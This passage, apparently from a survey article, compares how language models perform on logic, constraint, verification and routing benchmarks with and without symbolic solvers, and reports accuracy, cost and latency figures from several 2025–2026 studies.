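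BoardgameQA requires little search. Ishay and Lee point out that the stated priorities leave only one set of conclusions, so a model can resolve each conflict with a simple procedure. They add that the models may have seen the benchmark in training, since it dates from 2023. The average fell slightly because DeepSeek V3 often failed to write a working program, while the four reasoning models rose from 88.0% to 92.0%.

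A solver can also lower a capable model's score. On the disguised block-stacking problems of Mystery Blocksworld, o4-mini scored 81.0% alone and 72.7% with ASP, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 66.3% to 96.7%. On average across all the benchmarks, o4-mini led Flash without a solver (63.4% to 43.3%) but trailed it with one (82.3% to 86.9%). Ishay and Lee suggest that Flash is better at writing programs and o4-mini at reasoning directly.

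These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones can probably solve larger puzzles alone, so the size at which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed is not a fixed limit.

### Newer models with Python and solvers

Pati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MathConstraint*, tested models from the spring of 2026 on 329 combinatorial problems, such as colouring a graph or placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The model had to give a valid solution or state that none exists, and a solver checked the answer. Each model worked once without tools and once with a Python environment that included SAT and SMT solvers, for up to eight rounds of tool use. (A SAT solver decides whether a formula made of true-or-false variables can be true.)

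The last column gives the number of problems on which the model, working without tools, reached the limit on the length of its reply.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Cut off, without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% | 55 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 66.6% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% | 128 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% | 135 |
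| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 36.5% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% | 16 |

Tools raised the average by 28 points for the six models that Pati and colleagues class as frontier models, and by about 20 points for all twelve models. Sonnet gained the most. Without tools, it judged correctly whether a solution exists 72.0% of the time, but the solutions it gave were usually invalid. Pati and colleagues attribute this to the test settings, which gave Sonnet no extra room to reason before answering, and running code made up for that.

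The settings also affect the other gains. Each reply was limited to 16,384 tokens, and a model with tools had several replies. Opus lost 128 problems without tools because it reached the limit, but only 4 with tools. Some of its improvement may come from the extra tokens, and a higher limit would probably have raised its score without tools.

The experiment measures what a model gains from running code, and only some of that code calls a solver. In 60% of Sonnet's code runs, the program tried out possibilities in ordinary loops, and only 30% used a SAT or SMT solver. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 47% and 41%.

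Some models gained nothing because they used the tools badly. GPT-OSS-120B formally submitted an answer on only 4 of the 329 problems, and the researchers' software had to extract its other answers from its final text. On an easier set of 266 problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell from 82.7% to 71.8% when it had tools.

Accuracy also depends on the number of rounds. Pati and colleagues cut the recorded runs off after four rounds and scored the shortened runs. Sonnet's accuracy dropped from 70.5% to 33.7%, and GPT-5.5's from 80.9% to 63.2%. The models had not been told of a limit, so they might have done better if they had planned for four rounds.

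### A model in place of the solver

A different test removes the reading and leaves only the rules. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?*, the 2025 benchmark in which models did clingo's job, included two easier tasks besides computing answer sets. In one, the model decided whether a single statement is true, false or unknown. In the other, it judged whether a proposed set is an answer set. These are the scores of o3-mini, one of the best of the 14 models, on programs in ASP notation:

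| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Decide one statement | 98% |
| Judge a proposed answer set | 86% |
| Compute an answer set, synthetic programs | 60% |
| Compute an answer set, real-world programs | 26% |

The first two scores are F1 values and the last two are shares of exactly correct answers, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But small errors would produce a drop of this kind. An answer set in the benchmark has about 22 statements on average. A model that gets each statement right 98% of the time, independently of the others, gets all 22 right only 64% of the time.

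Negation made the programs much harder for the models, which on average answered 56.1% correctly without negation and 19.4% with it. When models judged proposed answer sets, they rejected 41% of the correct ones and accepted 39% of those with one statement missing. They were better at noticing altered statements than missing ones.

Predicate names also affected the models, although they make no difference to clingo's results. Models were somewhat better at deciding single statements when the predicates were English words than when they were `P1` and `P2`. Random words worked as well as words that fitted the rule, so the names helped even when they offered no clue to the answer.

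### Rules that contradict a model's training

Models find it even harder to follow rules that conflict with what they have learned. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on programs in a simplified version of C. Each prompt contained a program and a complete set of formal rules for running it.

In one version, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols such as plus and minus, so `x = 7 - 2;` set x to 9. Another version replaced the symbols with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script, whose meanings the model could learn only from the rules. An interpreter that followed the same rules supplied the correct answers.

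With the ordinary meanings, models correctly predicted the variables' final values for up to 90% of the programs. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when the meanings changed and the programs became more complicated. Because the programs changed too, this figure doesn't show how much of the drop came from the new meanings alone. When the models had to write out every step of a run, most scored zero and the best reached 35%. According to CosmicAI's *Exploring the question* (2026), a summary from the researchers' institute, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was reliable on all three kinds of task, and it too failed on programs with nested loops and complex control flow.

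On the PARARULE-Plus problems, which use two meanings of "not", o4-mini showed the same weakness on a small scale when it slipped back into the usual meaning. Contracts and policies often define words in their own way. If the lab defined "staff" to include contractors, for example, a solver would apply that definition in every case, but only if the model identified it and wrote it down.

### Questions that depend on background knowledge

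A solver is least useful when the facts are missing from the text. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (Chen, 2025) used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock. One small model, Llama 2 7B, wrote down relevant premises from memory. Another, CodeQwen1.5 7B, translated them into ASP, and clingo derived the answer.

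This system got 54.5% of the questions right, while Llama 2 alone, reasoning step by step, got 60.6%. Syntax was not the main problem, since Chen had restricted the translating model to output that fits clingo's grammar, which cut unanswered questions from 17.8% to 1.5%.

Chen blames the rest of the gap on the translation. For example, one premise might give a date as "1519" and another as "16th century", which clingo cannot compare. The gap may also exist because a model working in English can give the right answer even when its written premises don't support it, while clingo cannot. Both scores are close to the 50% that guessing would achieve, and the models are old and small, so the experiment provides little evidence about current systems.

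### Stronger models gain less

A solver adds little by first working out something the model can work out by itself. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* with VerIbmc, a system that proves properties of C programs. The hard part of such a proof is usually finding a loop invariant, a condition that holds before a loop starts and after every pass through it.

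Take a loop that starts with x = 1. As long as x is at most 10, it sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x. The task is to prove that y is below 10 at the end. VerIbmc goes through these steps:

1. ESBMC, a verification tool built on SMT solvers, tries to prove the property directly. It can't.
2. Ordinary code lists simple comparisons between variables and constants, and ESBMC keeps those it can prove to be invariants. It finds x ≥ 1, which does not settle the question.
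3. A language model proposes further conditions, and ESBMC tests each part of them. Here the model might propose that either x = 1 or x + y = 11, and ESBMC would confirm it.
4. ESBMC combines the proven conditions. After the loop x is at least 11, so y is at most 0, and the property holds.

Pirzada and colleagues ran five models on 499 problems, with and without the symbolic stage. The version without that stage skipped step 2 and accepted a model's proposal only as a whole.

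| Model | Solved without the symbolic stage | Solved with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 307 | 342 | +35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 328 | 352 | +24 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 380 | 382 | +2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 409 | 424 | +15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 428 | 431 | +3 |

On a stricter count, which excludes problems that are solvable only if integers have no size limit, the symbolic stage gained Llama 36 problems and GPT-OSS-120B none. The symbolic stage by itself solved 75 problems with every model, but GPT-OSS-120B could find the same invariants without it. The last difference in the table is probably an artefact, because the figures with the symbolic stage are the best of three runs and the others come from a single run. GPT-OSS-120B solved 428, 431 and 428 problems in its three runs.

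The gain doesn't shrink steadily as models get stronger, since GPT-OSS-20B gained more than the weaker Qwen2.5 32B. The strongest model no longer needed help finding invariants, but it still relied on ESBMC for the proof, because ESBMC checked every proposal in both versions.

Expert-written tax rules likewise helped newer models with calculations less than they helped older ones. In MathConstraint, GPT-5.5 had the best score without tools and gained 14 points with them, while Sonnet gained 52. But tools can help a strong model more when the problems are harder. They raised GPT-5.5's score only from 87.6% to 91.7% on the easier MathConstraint set, and the gain was more than three times as large on the harder set, which has larger instances and new types of problem.

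Systems that prove theorems in Lean go further in this direction, since the model does the searching and Lean only checks the result. AlphaProof, Aristotle and Hilbert, which *Turing Agent* (2026) lists among such systems, use Lean or a similar proof assistant to test and guide their attempts. The agent in *OpenProver* (2026) first finds a proof in words, then writes it in Lean and corrects it from Lean's error messages. Lean has a small core program that certifies the finished proof, so mistakes made during the search do no harm. Lean does not check whether the formal proof matches the original text, and the system in *AIProver* (2026) leaves that to a judge outside Lean. Translating a proof into Lean also remains laborious, and according to *OpenProver* it is often harder than finding the proof in words.

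### Cost, speed and choosing a solver for each question

Tools can make an answer cheaper as well as more accurate. In MathConstraint, tools cut GPT-5.5's time per problem from 175 seconds to 91 and its cost from 28 cents to 15, because short programs replaced long reasoning. Tools raised Sonnet's time per problem from 51 seconds to 94 and its cost from 7 cents to 17, but it solved so many more problems that its cost per correct answer fell from about 36 cents to 25.

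Running the solver usually takes little time and money compared with running the model. Ishay and Lee report an average runtime of 2.3 seconds, presumably for clingo alone, since the models would need longer than that to write a program. Their main experiments cost about $3,800 in model fees.

That is a reason to skip the model whenever a solver can handle a question directly. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) describes such a system, which runs Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Before the model runs, a router sorts each question into one of four types. Arithmetic, algebra and logic questions go to three separate solvers, and only word problems go to the model.

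The router replaces each word with one of twelve classes, such as "number", "operator" or "name", and checks the resulting sequence against a small set of learned patterns. "Calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number, which fits the pattern for arithmetic. This takes less than 0.05 milliseconds.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same solvers as tools and let it decide when to call them. They tested both systems on 100 questions:

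| Type of question | Router | Model choosing its tools | Median time, symbolic solver or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 95% | 1 ms |
| Algebra | 100% | 76% | 11 ms |
| Logic | 100% | 59% | 2 ms |
| Word problems | 93% | 5% | 137 s |
| All | 98.3% | 58.7% | |

(The times come from an earlier version of the system that used the same solvers and hand-written routing rules.)

The model choosing its own tools often failed to call the logic solver, and it wrote malformed calls for algebra. These failures account for about half of the 40-point gap. The rest comes from word problems, where the router's model could use 512 tokens. With only 30 tokens, it solved 12% of them, and the router's overall score fell to 78.0%. Raising the limit from 30 to 512 tokens increased the router's energy use per question from 33 to 141 milliwatt-hours, compared with 75 for the model choosing its own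 tools.

The test questions were also easy to route, because each type came from a different source with its own style. Hand-written rules sorted them perfectly too. The logic questions consisted of short, regular sentences such as "All cats are animals", which ordinary code could convert into facts and rules. A language model would first have to translate a contract or a lab policy, which would reintroduce errors that the solver can't detect.

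A router can also choose a solver after the translation has begun. The router in *SymbolLKG* (2026) examines a graph of the problem's facts, rules and constraints. It picks Z3 if there are many constraints or numbers, Prover9 if the problem consists mostly of rules without numbers, and Pyke for direct questions about relations, such as who someone's father is.

Routing mistakes can be hard to see in an overall score. Sadhu and colleagues tried a second method of learning the patterns, which sent 9 of the 25 word problems to the wrong place. Overall accuracy fell by 3.7 points, from 78.0% to 74.3%, but the model was limited to 30 tokens in that test and failed most word problems anyway. With 512 tokens, each of those nine mistakes would probably have turned a correct answer into a wrong one.
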